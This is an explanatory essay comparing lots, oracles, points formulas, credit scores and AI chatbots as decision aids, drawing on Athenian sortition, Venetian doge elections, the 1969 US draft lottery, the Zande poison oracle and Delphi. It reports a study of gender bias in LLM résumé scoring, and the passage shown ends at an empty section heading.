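# Lots, oracles, formulas and credit scores as precedents for relying on AI advice

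## What does it mean to hand a decision to a lot, an oracle or a formula?

A non-deliberative decision aid is a device or procedure that gives an answer without anyone weighing the reasons in the particular case. The older examples are lots, oracles, actuarial formulas and credit scores, which people have used to fill public offices, divide land, identify the guilty, sort the unemployed and grant or refuse loans. AI advisors are the recent addition. An AI advisor is an AI system, today usually a chatbot built on a large language model, that somebody asks what to believe or do. The long histories of the older devices bear on how relying on AI advice might affect accountability, the legitimacy of decisions and people's own judgment. How far the comparison holds depends on what each device does, and a small case shows how they differ.

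### One place, two applicants

A college has one place left on a nursing course and two applicants for it, a woman and a man. Both have eight top grades and five years of care work. He scored 16 out of 20 in the interview and she scored 15, but the admissions officer attributes the difference to the interviewer's mood. The officer has read both files twice and can find no reason to prefer either applicant.

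She could toss a coin. Thomas Aquinas, in *Whether divination by drawing lots is unlawful?*, an article of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologica*, quotes Augustine's view that when two people have equal claims to something only one can have, the giver can do nothing more just than draw lots. Boyle (1997), in *Organizations selecting people*, similarly held that fair selection requires, among other things, that an organization treat candidates as equals when it cannot measure any difference between them.

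A lot is a random draw that chooses a person, shares out a good or burden, or settles a question. Using one to fill public offices or juries is called sortition. A coin toss between two applicants carries no information about them, and nobody pretends that it does. The political scientist Peter Stone considers this the whole point of a lottery. In *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), he describes a "sanitizing effect" in which a lottery keeps bribes and prejudices out of a decision by excluding reasons of every kind. Because it excludes good reasons too, the method suits ties better than most other choices. Stone doesn't limit it to ties, though. In The Irish Times' *Unthinkable*, a piece on awarding college places by lottery, he prefers a draw to any distribution that rests on bad reasons.

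People who hand a decision to a lot still make some choices themselves. Elster (1987), following a 1619 treatise on lots by Thomas Gataker, describes a lottery in *Taming Chance* as "an intentional choice to make the decision by a nonintentional mechanism". Someone decides to toss a coin, chooses who is in the draw, and assigns heads to one of the applicants. A second toss could settle who is heads, but someone would have to assign the sides for that toss too, so eventually a person has to assign them without a toss.

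Suppose the officer consults an oracle instead. Divination is a procedure that people believe reveals hidden facts or future events, and an oracle is the person, place or object they consult. She might ask a diviner which applicant will make the better nurse, or open a Bible at random and look for guidance in the verse. She might even toss the same coin, but she would now believe that the result reveals who will make the better nurse. Aquinas distinguished between lots cast to decide who should receive something, to learn what one ought to do, and to learn what will happen. He argued that only the question of who receives what can sensibly be left to chance. A person who casts lots to learn the future must suppose that something directs how they fall.

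Gataker pointed out, and Elster repeats, that if the lot is God's sentence, there is no need to check beforehand whether the people in the draw are fit for the office, since God can avoid choosing unfit ones. People checked anyway, which Elster takes as a sign that they were ambivalent about the method. Aquinas grouped lots with the ordeal, a physical test such as carrying hot iron that was used to establish guilt or innocence, because in both cases people do something and watch the result to learn what is hidden.

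An oracle, then, is supposed to provide knowledge, but it may not. In *Divination*, Hong (2025) argues, against many fellow anthropologists, that divination is fundamentally what it appears to be, a way of producing information, usually for a decision. He defines it broadly as any cultural practice for getting information whose mechanism looks implausible by present scientific standards, regardless of its success rate. A Chinese method that predicts a baby's sex from the mother's age and the month of conception therefore counts as divination. Guessing from the shape of her belly does not, because a biological link is at least conceivable, even though the guess does no better than chance.

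A points formula is a different sort of thing again. Mechanical prediction combines the information about a case by a fixed formula or table, while holistic judgment combines the same information in someone's head (older psychology calls it clinical judgment). Let the college's formula be

S = 5g + 3y + r

where g is the number of top grades, y the years of care work and r the interview mark. The man scores 40 + 15 + 16 = 71 and the woman 40 + 15 + 15 = 70, so he gets the place. Now imagine that the college has kept records, and that 82 of every 100 past students with 71 points finished the course, against 81 of every 100 with 70. That is real knowledge, and anyone with the records can check it. But it is knowledge about groups. Nothing in it tells the officer whether this man would be one of the 82 or one of the 18, and the single point that decided the matter was the interviewer's mood.

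Risk scores work on the same principle. A risk score is a number from a formula that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, miss court or default. A credit score is a risk score that ranks borrowers by how likely they are to repay. The European Union's top court (CJEU) explained the principle in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) describes scoring as assigning a person to a group of others with comparable characteristics and expecting similar behaviour.

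However, a formula can produce a number without anyone having measured anything. When Poland's labour ministry built a points formula to sort the unemployed into three categories, an internal report set the target shares at roughly 20, 60 and 20 per cent. The developers tried variants on pilot data until the totals matched those shares, without estimating anyone's chances of finding work.

Lastly, the officer could paste both files into a chatbot and ask it to choose. Unlike the older devices, a chatbot takes almost any question in ordinary language and gives reasons for its answer. It still fits the definition, whatever happens inside the model, because no person has weighed those reasons for these two applicants.

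A candidate's gender might tip the answer. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under twelve male and twelve female names, with everything else unchanged. Female-named candidates scored an average of 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale. The effect was weakest, though still present, for nursing posts, and one model, Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant gap at the outset. Telling the models to disregard name and gender made no meaningful difference, but taking the name out removed nearly all of the effect. None of the five is among today's strongest models, so the size of the gap may not carry over to those. A gap this small would rarely change the choice between a strong candidate and a weak one, but it could decide between two equal candidates, and the officer would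 see only a sensible-looking paragraph about the winner's merits.

| Device | Source of the answer | Visibility of the workings | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Physical chance | Complete, if both applicants watch the toss and know their sides | Nobody, once the parties have agreed to abide by it |
| Oracle | A sign, which a diviner or the questioner interprets | The ritual is often public; the interpretation is much harder to check | The person consulting, if they dare; the interpreter, by reading the sign differently |
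| Points formula | Weights fixed in advance, applied to recorded facts | Complete if the owner publishes the weights, slight if not | The official or lender, where the rules allow it |
| Chatbot | A model's output, shaped by its training and by the question | The answer and its stated reasons are readable; the computation behind them is not | The person who asked |

Some real procedures combine a formula with a lot. Elster reports that West German medical schools rated applicants on a points system and then chose among them by a draw in which each applicant's chance was proportional to their points.

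### When advice becomes the decision

Delegation means letting a device settle a decision or recommend an answer. It is binding if the device settles the decision, and advisory if a person receives the recommendation and then decides. An override is a decision, by a person with the authority to make it, to depart from what the device recommends. A coin toss hardly works except as binding delegation, since an officer who tosses again because she disliked the result is choosing for herself. Formulas and chatbots are usually advisory, while oracles have served in both roles. In a separate short work on lots, Aquinas used the term "advisory lot" for one that people cast to learn what to do when human counsel cannot remove the doubt. The term describes the kind of question they asked, not whether they were free to ignore the answer.

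A score that is formally advisory can in practice determine the decision, as the SCHUFA case shows. A lender refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held, it told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The CJEU ruled that when a score plays that determining role, producing it is already an automated decision under EU data protection law. The judges reasoned that otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation of the logic, because the agency would not owe her one if it had not made the decision, and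 the bank generally did not have the information to give one.

Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* describes a system that Poland's job centres used from 2014. It gave each of 24 items of data about a jobseeker between 0 and 8 points and used the total to choose a category, which determined the help the person could apply for. The designers meant the result as advice and left the final decision to a clerk, but Niklas reports that many clerks regarded the computer as the definitive decision-maker.

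A clerk had to justify departing from the recommended category but not following it. A loan officer who sees a score but none of the data behind it has no basis for disputing it. Neither case is quite automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when other available information shows that it is wrong. Someone who follows a score because they have nothing better to go on may be acting sensibly, but the delegation has still become binding.

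### Accountability, legitimacy and the erosion of judgment

Accountability requires an identifiable person or body that must explain a decision, can face sanctions for it and can be made to correct it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by Mark Bovens, gives a similar account, in which an actor has to explain and justify conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The duty to correct is an addition to his wording. Evidence of accountability would be a case in which someone demanded an explanation, a named person or body gave it, and a penalty or correction followed where the decision was wrong. The college's officer can meet part of this standard even when she tosses a coin, because she can explain why she tossed it and show that it was fair, though she cannot explain why it came up heads.

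Legitimacy is the acceptance of a decision as rightful, even by those who lose by it. Evidence of it would come from comparing how these losers behave and what they say with the behavior and statements of people who lost the same thing by another method. This acceptance can be undeserved, as in a story from Herodotus that Elster retells. Darius and his rivals for the Persian throne agreed that it should go to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place on a certain day. To make his horse neigh, Darius had arranged for it to be there with a mare beforehand. His rivals had accepted the procedure because they believed it was random, and Elster argues that the perceived fairness of a lottery rests on this sort of belief.

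Erosion of judgment is a lasting loss of the ability or willingness to decide unaided. An officer who relies on the points formula every spring has not necessarily lost either. There would be evidence of erosion if, after the formula was withdrawn, she chose worse or more reluctantly than she did before she had it, or than colleagues who never used it.

### How much a precedent can prove

A precedent can show that something has happened, how it happened and under what conditions. In the SCHUFA case, advice turned into a decision because banks almost always followed a low score and neither the applicant nor the bank could see the weights behind it. Anyone assessing a new advisory device can check for those conditions, but the case cannot show that the device will go the same way. The Polish job centres are a good reason for caution. With the same software and rules, some clerks let the computer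 decide, others treated the profile as one part of a wider diagnosis, and others adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected.

Working out why people kept using a device is harder still. Elster discusses the Naskapi hunters of Labrador, who burned a caribou's shoulder blade and used the cracks and spots to decide which way to hunt. One conjecture is that this made their movements irregular, so the animals could not learn to avoid them. Even if it did, Elster points out, that effect would explain the custom only if the hunters intended it or if its results somehow helped keep the custom alive. A modern reader can find a clever use for almost any old practice, but the people who followed it may have had entirely different reasons.

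Surviving records of divination favour states and elites, who had scribes and a motive to use them. Hong notes that Chinese historical records contain many dreams about suns and dragons, symbols of imperial power, which princes and other contenders for the throne used or made up to support their claims. A farming family's response to a bad dream was much less likely to reach an archive. Divination may therefore look more like an instrument of government than it was for most of the people who used it.

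People also retell mainly the striking cases. Hong says divination looks effective partly because people preferentially report its successes, and he warns that ethnographers select what they report as well. The scholarship on lots has the same weakness. Gataker's collection includes the case of the Persian king Cambyses, whose army ran out of food and chose a tenth of its own men by lot to eat, and Elster repeated it in 1987. Nobody wrote down the thousands of uneventful draws that settled who got which strip of field. Cases gathered this way can't be used to estimate how often a draw was rigged or how often people quietly ignored an oracle.

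## Why did states choose officials and share out burdens by lot?

Athens is an exception to this poor record-keeping. *The Athenian Constitution*, written in the fourth century BC by Aristotle or perhaps one of his pupils, describes how the Athenians filled each of the city's offices and, in some cases, what had gone wrong before. Governments have drawn lots for several reasons, but in nearly all the well-documented cases one reason was distrust of whoever would otherwise have chosen.

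### Athens

The Athenians filled most routine civil posts by lot, including those of the market inspectors, prison keepers, road commissioners and the auditors who checked the other officials. They also drew lots for the Council of Five Hundred, which prepared the business of the citizens' Assembly and took fifty men from each of the city's ten tribes. One councillor at a time, also chosen by lot, presided for a night and a day. He held the public seal and the keys to the treasuries, and he could never preside again.

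The Athenians elected their generals and all other military officers, along with a few civil officials such as the superintendent of springs. Elster takes the elected posts to be those that needed special qualifications, and says the Athenians thought virtually everyone competent to do the rest. The Assembly could re-elect a general any number of times, but nobody could hold a civil office more than once, except that a man could serve on the Council twice. The Council alone therefore needed at least 5,000 different men every twenty years.

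Every incoming official, whether drawn by lot or elected, had to pass a scrutiny in a law court before taking office, and the nine archons (the senior magistrates) faced the Council as well. The examiner asked an archon who his parents and grandfathers were, where his family tomb was, whether he treated his parents well and paid his taxes, and whether he had served on campaign. He then asked if anyone wished to accuse the man. The jurors voted even if nobody did, in case an unscrupulous candidate had got rid of his accusers. None of the questions Aristotle lists tested whether the man could do the job. Even legal qualifications were not always enforced. The law required the treasurers of Athena to come from the richest class, but in practice a poor man took the post if he won the draw.

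The Athenian Assembly voted ten times a year on whether the magistrates were doing their duty. When magistrates left office, auditors checked their accounts and took suspects to court, where a jury could make anyone guilty of embezzlement or bribe-taking repay ten times the sum. For three days after a magistrate passed this audit, anyone could still submit a written charge against him to an examiner and propose a penalty. Athens thus held officials closely accountable for their conduct in office, but it held nobody responsible for their selection.

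The Athenians also shared out burdens by lot. Men in their sixtieth year had to serve as arbitrators in private lawsuits, and a draw decided which cases each of them took. Anyone who refused lost his civil rights, unless he was abroad or already held another office.

Drawing lots did not by itself prevent corruption. The demes, or local districts, once each had a share of certain posts to fill, and they sold them. The Athenians therefore began drawing officials for most of these posts from the whole tribe, though the demes kept their seats on the Council.

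### The allotment machine

Juries decided lawsuits, audits and political trials, so people had good reason to bribe them. The Athenians picked jurors with a kleroterion, a stone slab with columns of slots for name tickets and a tube down the side for black and white cubes. Each tribe divided its jurors into ten sections and gave every man a boxwood ticket with his name and his section's letter. Each machine served five sections, with one column for each.

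Suppose that 100 men turn up at one machine, twenty from each section, and that the courts need 60 of them. The tickets fill 20 rows of five. The archon puts in one white cube for every five jurors he needs, which makes 12, and 8 black cubes for the remaining rows. The cubes drop out one at a time in random order. If the first is white, the five men in the top row serve; if it is black, they take their tickets back and go home. The second cube settles the second row, and so on down the slab. At the end 12 white cubes have admitted 12 × 5 = 60 jurors, 12 from each section. (The men who hung up the tickets, themselves picked by lot so that no one could make a habit of tampering, served in any case, and the example ignores them.)

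Each man has a 12 in 20 chance of serving, whichever row his ticket is in. If chosen, he draws a lettered counter that assigns him to a court, and an attendant hands him a staff in that court's colour, so that he would stand out in any other. If five courts are sitting, a man who has taken a bribe beforehand has a chance of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 of hearing the case he was paid for. A litigant who bribes 100 men can expect 12 of them on his jury, and most juries had 500 members. Because a random jury resembles the crowd it comes from, he must bribe about 2,100 men, half of everyone who turned up that day, to expect a majority of 251 from bribes alone.

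Someone who bribed a juror after the draw could not see how the juror voted. Each juror used two brass ballots, one with a hollow stem and one with a solid stem, and covered the ends with his fingers as he dropped them into the urns.

### Venice

The doge of Venice held office for life, and a family that kept the post could have turned the republic into a monarchy. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, the nobles of the Great Council chose him by alternating draws and votes. Molinari (2018), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, sets out the ten rounds, which began with all the council's members aged thirty or over:

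| A draw cut the group to | The remaining men elected | Approvals each nominee needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30, then 9 | a new group of 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 12 | a new group of 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 9 | a new group of 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 11 | a new group of 41 | 9 of 11 |
| no draw | the doge | 25 of 41 |

No statement of purpose from the designers survives, so historians have to infer the reason for each stage. The draws made it impossible to predict who would be among the final 41, and so whom to bribe. The votes kept some judgment in the process, which a pure lottery would have removed. No group could contain two members of one family, and a nominee's relatives could not vote on him. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, noticed that every round but the last required approval from three quarters of the group, rounded up. With that threshold, two or three small factions could not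 combine to outvote the largest. The final group had 41 members because an earlier group of 40 had tied in 1229. Mowbray and Gollmann suspect that the process began with two draws because nobody could properly mix 480 balls in an urn, while 30 were easy to mix.

They also calculated how the system treated minorities, assuming two disciplined factions in a council of 480. Seven of the first nine men had to approve each name, so any three of them could hold up the election until the others reached a deal with them. A faction with 138 members, about 29 per cent, was more likely than not to get at least three of the nine places. By their calculation, a faction with a quarter of the council would win the dogeship about one time in eight.

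Bribery still worked in Venice, though less predictably. In a simple majority vote, a candidate who buys just over half the voters is sure to win. Mowbray and Gollmann's formula gives a candidate who had bought 60 per cent of the council only about a two-in-three chance of winning under the Venetian rules. Molinari similarly notes that when a vote has a fixed threshold and the count is close to it, a few defectors can change the result and are therefore worth bribing. When the voters are drawn by lot, a few extra supporters improve a faction's chances only slightly.

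It is harder to say how well this protected the republic. Only two of the 75 doges after 1268 came from the same family as their predecessor, compared with seven of the 43 before, but the new procedure didn't cause this drop. Such successions had already stopped two centuries earlier, when Venice forbade doges to appoint a co-regent. The draws also didn't open the office to new families, since 70 of the 75 doges came from families that already sat on the council in 1297.

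The person who drew the lots was also a weak point. From 1328 this was the first boy whom the youngest member of the inner council saw after praying at St Mark's on election day. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy and sent him to the right spot. They also show that seven rounds would have given almost the same odds as ten, and suspect that the length was partly for show. A long public ritual let the nobles demonstrate to each other, and to the city's trading partners, that they took the choice seriously and would accept the result.

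Genoa also had an elaborate voting system, but it did not bring peace. Its constitution of 1528 sorted the nobility into 28 groups and promised them equal representation through several rounds of nomination, voting and lot. Molinari (2023), in *Much ado about nothing*, simulated these rounds using data on the nobility of the time and found that the process was heavily biased. She concludes that the reform could not have reconciled the nobles.

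### The draft lottery of December 1969

In the 1960s local boards had wide latitude to decide which young Americans the army would conscript for Vietnam. According to *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2020), poor men, black men and high-school graduates served at higher rates than others. President Nixon replaced the boards' choice with a lottery of birthdays. Officials would put the 366 possible dates in random order, and the army would call up men born on the first date first.

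*Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) reprints a newspaper account of the preparations, which the officer in charge confirmed as basically correct. Two officers sealed the 31 January dates in capsules, put them in a wooden box and pushed them to one side with a cardboard divider. They poured the 29 February capsules into the empty side, pushed them in with the January ones, and so on through December. As a result, the January capsules were mixed eleven times and the December capsules only once. One of the officers shook the box several times and carried it up three flights of stairs. On 1 December, officials poured the capsules into a glass bowl two feet deep without stirring them, and the people drawing mostly took capsules from the top.

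In a fair draw every month's average place in the order should be close to 183.5. January's average was 201.2 and March's was 225.8, but November's was 148.7 and December's 121.5, so men born late in the year were likelier to go. Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, gives a simple test. Of the 183 dates in the second half of the year, 109 landed in the first half of the call-up order, compared with 74 of the 183 dates in the first half of the year. The expected number is 91.5 in each case, and so is the expected number for the later half of the order, which makes four counts that each miss by 17.5. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared misses, each divided by the expected number:

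χ² = 4 × 17.5² / 91.5 ≈ 13.4

A fair draw would give a figure that high less than once in 2,000 attempts.

The same thing had happened in the draft lottery of 1940. Officials emptied 9,000 capsules into a bowl in batches of about a hundred and stirred them with a paddle that witnesses thought too short. No number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. Fienberg complains that the organisers in 1969 had learned nothing from it.

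Within weeks a memo about the problem reached Nixon, and Senator Edward Kennedy wrote to the National Academy of Sciences to ask how to make the next draw truly random. The question went to the statistician John Tukey. In draft testimony that Johnson and colleagues found among his papers, Tukey argued that randomness is a property of the process and can't be judged from a single result. He recommended combining two independent sources of chance, and gave the example of two people who each toss a coin and base the decision on whether the coins match. If one of them brings a two-headed penny, the other's fair coin still makes the outcome fifty-fifty.

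The draw of July 1970 followed much of this advice. Officials loaded one drum with dates and another with numbers, each in an order taken from tables of random numbers, and then paired dates with numbers by drawing one capsule from each drum. The idea of loading the capsules in random order may have come from Jonathan Still, a graduate student who had written to the draft authorities and received a form reply. Tukey also had officials run trials with black and white capsules to see how long the drums had to turn to mix the capsules. One drum broke down half an hour into the draw, but Starr tested the results and found no bias, with a chi-square of 0.46.

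The repair did nothing for men in the first draw, because the order setting up the lottery fixed each man's number for as long as he remained liable. Elster argues that people may accept a draw as fair if every outcome is equally likely as far as anyone knows. The 1969 draw meets that standard fairly well. The officer who filled the bowl did not know which end of the box he had poured from, so nobody could have said beforehand whether a December birthday was good or bad luck. But the law required a random selection, and once newspapers published the averages, men born in December could blame their bad luck on a flaw in the draw, while men born in March could not.

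### What a lot is good for

Elster offers two main arguments for drawing lots. The first is indeterminacy, which covers more than exact ties. Candidates may be too close to tell apart with reasonable effort, as when an employer would gain little by ranking two hundred adequate applicants. Or their claims may not be comparable, as when doctors must weigh a teenager's need for treatment against a middle-aged man's. The second argument is about incentives and applies even when the ranking is clear. An army that took only the fittest men would give people a reason to injure themselves. A well-qualified official who knows in advance that he will get the post may be more dangerous than a less qualified one who doesn't, because others know whom to bribe.

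Stone thinks, in *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, that these arguments and a third from fairness are all the same argument. Each relies on what he calls the sanitizing effect, which is that a lottery keeps reasons of every kind out of a decision. That seems right for the Athenian juries, where bribery failed because nothing about a juror could affect where he sat. It fits Elster's point about costs less well, because an employer who draws lots to save money may have no bad reasons to keep out.

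Modern states rarely use lots, despite their usefulness. Elster attributes this to a reluctance to admit that reason cannot settle a question, and notes that lots have been more common where people could take the result for God's will. The legal theorist Neil Duxbury examined the same reluctance in the courts. *Play the lottery, win a million pounds or a legal ruling*, a Times Higher Education review of his work, quotes his view that people want "not right answers but attributable answers". They want someone to have decided, which would also explain the dislike of coin tosses that psychologists have found in experiments. Duxbury still tentatively supports a limited use of lots in law, partly on the grounds that chance already affects many rulings and an open draw would at least make this plain.

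The oldest objection is that lots exclude good reasons as well as bad ones. Fourteenth-century Florence drew its government every two months from bags of approved names. Elster quotes Leonardo Bruni, who granted early in the fifteenth century that the draws had ended the fights over elections. But Bruni thought they also put many unworthy men in office, because the people approving names took less care over an appointment that might be years away. He added that men who never had to compete for votes had no motive to behave well.

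According to a review of *The Luck of the Draw*, Stone holds that a lot is the proper method when excluding bad reasons matters more than losing good ones. This is sensible, but someone has to estimate both sides, and the answer depends a great deal on the place. Elster judges that lots suited Florence, where factions were dangerous and trust was low, but thinks they do more harm than good in a settled state with reasonably honest officials.

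States that used lots for serious business rarely relied on chance alone. Athens elected its generals, Venice followed almost every draw with a vote, and Florence had a committee vet the names first. These arrangements answer much of Bruni's complaint, but whoever does the vetting gains the power that the lot was supposed to remove. In Florence, the sitting government appointed most of the 144 vetters. The names they approved stayed secret, so many citizens may have waited patiently to be drawn, not knowing they had been rejected. Later the oligarchy filled a separate set of bags with names it had chosen, and nearly half the government was drawn from those.

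### Citizens' assemblies and research grants

Elster wrote in 1987 that lots had virtually no role in politics beyond breaking ties. Since then, some governments have convened citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people selected by lot hear evidence on a question and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018, which had 99 such members and an appointed chair, recommended liberalising the abortion law, and voters approved the change in a referendum. Organisers commonly invite a large random sample of people, most of whom decline, and then draw again from those who accept, with quotas for characteristics such as age and sex. The members are therefore more like volunteers than the Athenian arbitrators were. They also have much less to answer for than a magistrate facing an audit, because they only advise.

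Research funders have gone further and used lotteries to decide who gets money. The British Academy has done this since 2022 for its small grants, worth up to £10,000 each. Its fellows check whether each application is good enough, and a lottery then picks the winners from those that pass.

Elster had argued that awarding grants at random could do harm, even though peer review is costly and unreliable, because he was sure it would change who applied. He was right that the pool would change. Applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100 in the latest round that the Academy had counted by early 2025. However, around 60 per cent have passed the quality check in every round since the lottery began, so there is no sign that the newcomers are lowering the standard from one round to the next. Elster was discussing a lottery without such a check, which keeps hopeless applications out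 of the Academy's draw.

*Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond) found that applications rose disproportionately among Asian and British Asian researchers after the British Academy began awarding grants partly by lot. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that scholars from ethnic minorities were also winning more grants. One explanation is that people who expected biased reviewers to turn them down now think it worth applying. The change in who applied does not prove that the reviewers had been biased. The evidence also comes largely from the funder, because Emond works for the Academy and the newspaper's source was the Academy's chief executive.

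In *Sceptics and champions*, Davies and Ingram (2025) studied a university that used a partial lottery to share out money for improving its research culture. Some participants doubted that the method was fair, thought it too blunt, or worried about the quality of the winning projects. Davies and Ingram recommend showing applicants how much chance already affects ordinary peer review.

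## How were oracles and ordeals consulted, and who controlled the answer?

An oracle, unlike a drawn lot, was supposed to know something, so people worded their questions carefully. Whoever worded the question had some influence over the result, as did whoever carried out the ritual, read the sign or decided whether to ask again. These were often different people.

### The Zande poison oracle

The Azande of central Africa blamed most misfortunes on witchcraft, and they fed poison to chickens to find the witch responsible. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among them in the late 1920s and described the procedure in a 1937 book (abridged in Portuguese as *Bruxaria, oráculos e magia*). He kept a supply of the poison, called benge, and used the results to run his own household. He found this as satisfactory a way of managing his affairs as any other he knew.

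In a consultation of the Zande poison oracle, the owner supplied the poison, an operator gave it to the birds, and a questioner, usually the owner or a friend of his, spoke to it. The operator was often a boy of 12 to 16, because anyone who handled the poison had to abstain for several days from sex, fish and certain other foods. They met in the bush, away from the houses. The Pitt Rivers Museum's 1927 photograph *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* shows an operator called Bandutua pouring the liquid into a bird's beak while the questioner sits nearby and talks to the poison. The questioner set out the facts as carefully as he would in a prince's court, and onlookers interrupted if he left out something important. He ended by telling the poison to kill the bird if a certain thing was true and to spare it if not.

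A dispute between two people required a second bird, with the request reversed. If the question was whether a man had committed adultery, the questioner asked for the first bird to die if the man was guilty. If it died, he asked for the second bird to live if that verdict was true. If the first bird lived, he asked for the second to die if the verdict was true.

| First bird | Second bird | Verdict |
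|---|---|---|
| Dies | Lives | Guilty |
| Lives | Dies | Innocent |
| Dies | Dies | Invalid |
| Lives | Lives | Invalid |

Leeson (2014) points out in *Oracles* that the second test threw out the results of poison that was too strong or too weak. It also prevented anyone from tilting the verdict by bringing a stronger batch. If each bird dies with probability p, guilty and innocent verdicts both have probability p(1 − p), whatever p is. Evans-Pritchard saw 22 of 49 birds die, which makes p about 0.45. The two tests should then have agreed about half the time (2 × 0.45 × 0.55 ≈ 0.5), which fits his remark that they contradicted each other in about half of all cases.

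This balance depends on treating both birds alike, but the Azande sometimes gave the second bird fewer doses to save poison. If that cut its chance of dying from 45 to 35 per cent, the probability of a guilty verdict would be 0.45 × 0.65 ≈ 0.29 and that of an innocent one 0.55 × 0.35 ≈ 0.19. About 60 per cent of the valid verdicts would then go against the accused, without anyone intending it.

Evans-Pritchard did not think that the oracle's operator cheated, though Europeans who heard about the oracle usually assumed so. The operator worked a few feet from the interested parties, who largely directed what he did, and he seemed to know no more about the outcome than anyone else. A man who believed in witchcraft also had nothing to gain from cheating, since a false verdict would leave the real witch free to kill him. And the Azande did not think of benge as a natural poison, so it did not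 occur to them that a bigger dose could change the answer. They did recognise that someone sent by a court to consult the oracle could just kill a chicken and bring back its wing as proof, so the elder who did this job normally took two or three witnesses.

When the two tests disagreed, people asked again another day or looked for a reason. At one session a man called Bamina asked where he could safely live. The first two birds died, which meant he would die whether he moved or stayed. A third bird cleared another settlement, but the confirming test contradicted it. Someone suggested the oracle was tired, like a chief who had been hearing cases for hours. Another man thought it had foreseen some grave misfortune short of death.

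Social rank affected the outcome mainly by limiting who could consult the oracle and whose names they could put to it. Usually only married householders could afford the poison and the birds. Young men and the poor had to persuade a relative to ask for them, while older men could put a young man's name to the oracle and accuse him of adultery. Custom barred all women from using it except a few old women of high standing. Nobles were immune from accusations of witchcraft, according to *Witchcraft*, and rich commoners were partly immune.

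In court cases the Azande could take a verdict to a higher oracle. A man accused of adultery could ask for a test by a respectable member of the prince's court, whose oracle settled the matter. The king ranked above the princes. Zeitlyn stresses in *Spiders In and Out of Court* that the king's oracle used the same technique as everyone else's, and that his authority was what deterred people from challenging it. He adds that only the king and princes could notice certain contradictions. One family might blame a death on witchcraft while another believed the dead person was a witch killed by its own vengeance magic. The king and princes knew of both verdicts but did not discuss them.

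Most quarrels never got that far. A man whose oracle had named a neighbour sent him the dead bird's wing. The neighbour said he was sorry and had not known he was doing any harm, then blew out water as a sign of goodwill. Leeson argues that the oracle was useful because it settled at random which of two quarrelling neighbours should apologise.

### A state consultation at Delphi

At Delphi, the Pythia, the priestess of Apollo, answered enquirers on one day a month for nine months of the year. Her attendants first sprinkled a goat with cold water, and if it did not tremble, they took the god to be unwilling and called off the session. Greek cities sent envoys with a question their citizens had agreed on, often whether it would be better to take a particular action. Driediger-Murphy and Eidinow (2019) report in *Ancient Divination and Experience* that scholars generally agree communities did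 this to settle internal differences through an unbiased authority, usually outside the city.

The Athenians once took elaborate steps to prevent anyone from rigging the oracle's answer. Around 352 BC they could not decide whether to lease out some sacred land near Eleusis for farming. They wrote the two options on identical pieces of tin, rolled these up in wool and shook them in a bronze jar. An official drew them out, put one in a gold jar and the other in a silver jar, and sealed both. The envoys then asked the Pythia which jar the Athenians should obey. Neither she nor the envoys knew which option each jar held, so no one could have bribed her to favor one. The answer was to leave the land unfarmed.

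The Byzantine emperor Alexius I used two tablets to decide a question before a campaign against the Cumans, a nomadic people. According to Smithsonian magazine's *To Divine the Future, the Ancients Relied on These Chance-Based Fortune-Telling Tools*, he wrote the question on both and added "yes" to one and "no" to the other. A bishop left them sealed on an altar overnight, then picked one and read it out. Alexius's daughter wrote that he had not trusted his own judgment.

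Historians have argued for decades about whether the Pythia herself drew lots. In 1950 the French scholar Pierre Amandry proposed that she did so in ordinary consultations. He relied partly on a damaged inscription of an agreement between Delphi and the island of Skiathos, which seems to mention consulting with two beans. The usual Greek verb for the god's answering also means "to pick up". Aristotle's account of Athens uses it where the Pythia chooses, from a list of a hundred heroes, the ten after whom the city named its tribes. Plutarch, a priest at Delphi, tells a story in which the Thessalians sent beans marked with the names of candidates for king. One candidate's uncle slipped in an extra bean for his nephew, and the Pythia picked it.

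But Plutarch wrote centuries after the supposed event, and the verb may have lost its literal sense. In most ancient accounts, the Pythia answers in words. Lisa Maurizio reconsiders the evidence in a chapter of Driediger-Murphy and Eidinow's collection. The dispute bears on who controlled the answer, because a priestess who drew one of two beans could hardly shape it without cheating, while one who spoke could say almost anything.

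A city also had much to decide after receiving a spoken answer. When the Persians invaded in 480 BC, Herodotus writes, the Pythia told the Athenian envoys to flee to the ends of the earth. A prominent Delphian advised them to go back as suppliants and ask again. This time she said that a wooden wall would survive, and that "divine Salamis" would destroy the sons of women. Professional interpreters in Athens took this to foretell a defeat at sea off the island, and told people to leave the country. The politician Themistocles replied that the wall meant the fleet, and that the god would not have called Salamis divine if Athenians were going to die there. The Assembly preferred his reading, and the Greeks won the battle at Salamis.

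Bribery also happened, or at least Greeks believed it did. About ten years earlier, King Cleomenes of Sparta wanted to depose his fellow king, Demaratus. Demaratus's birth was in doubt, so the Spartans asked the oracle at Delphi who his father was. Cleomenes had won over an influential Delphian, who persuaded the Pythia to give the answer Cleomenes needed, and Demaratus lost his throne. When the plot came out, the Delphian fled and the Pythia lost her office, but Demaratus did not get his throne back.

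### The commander's sacrifice

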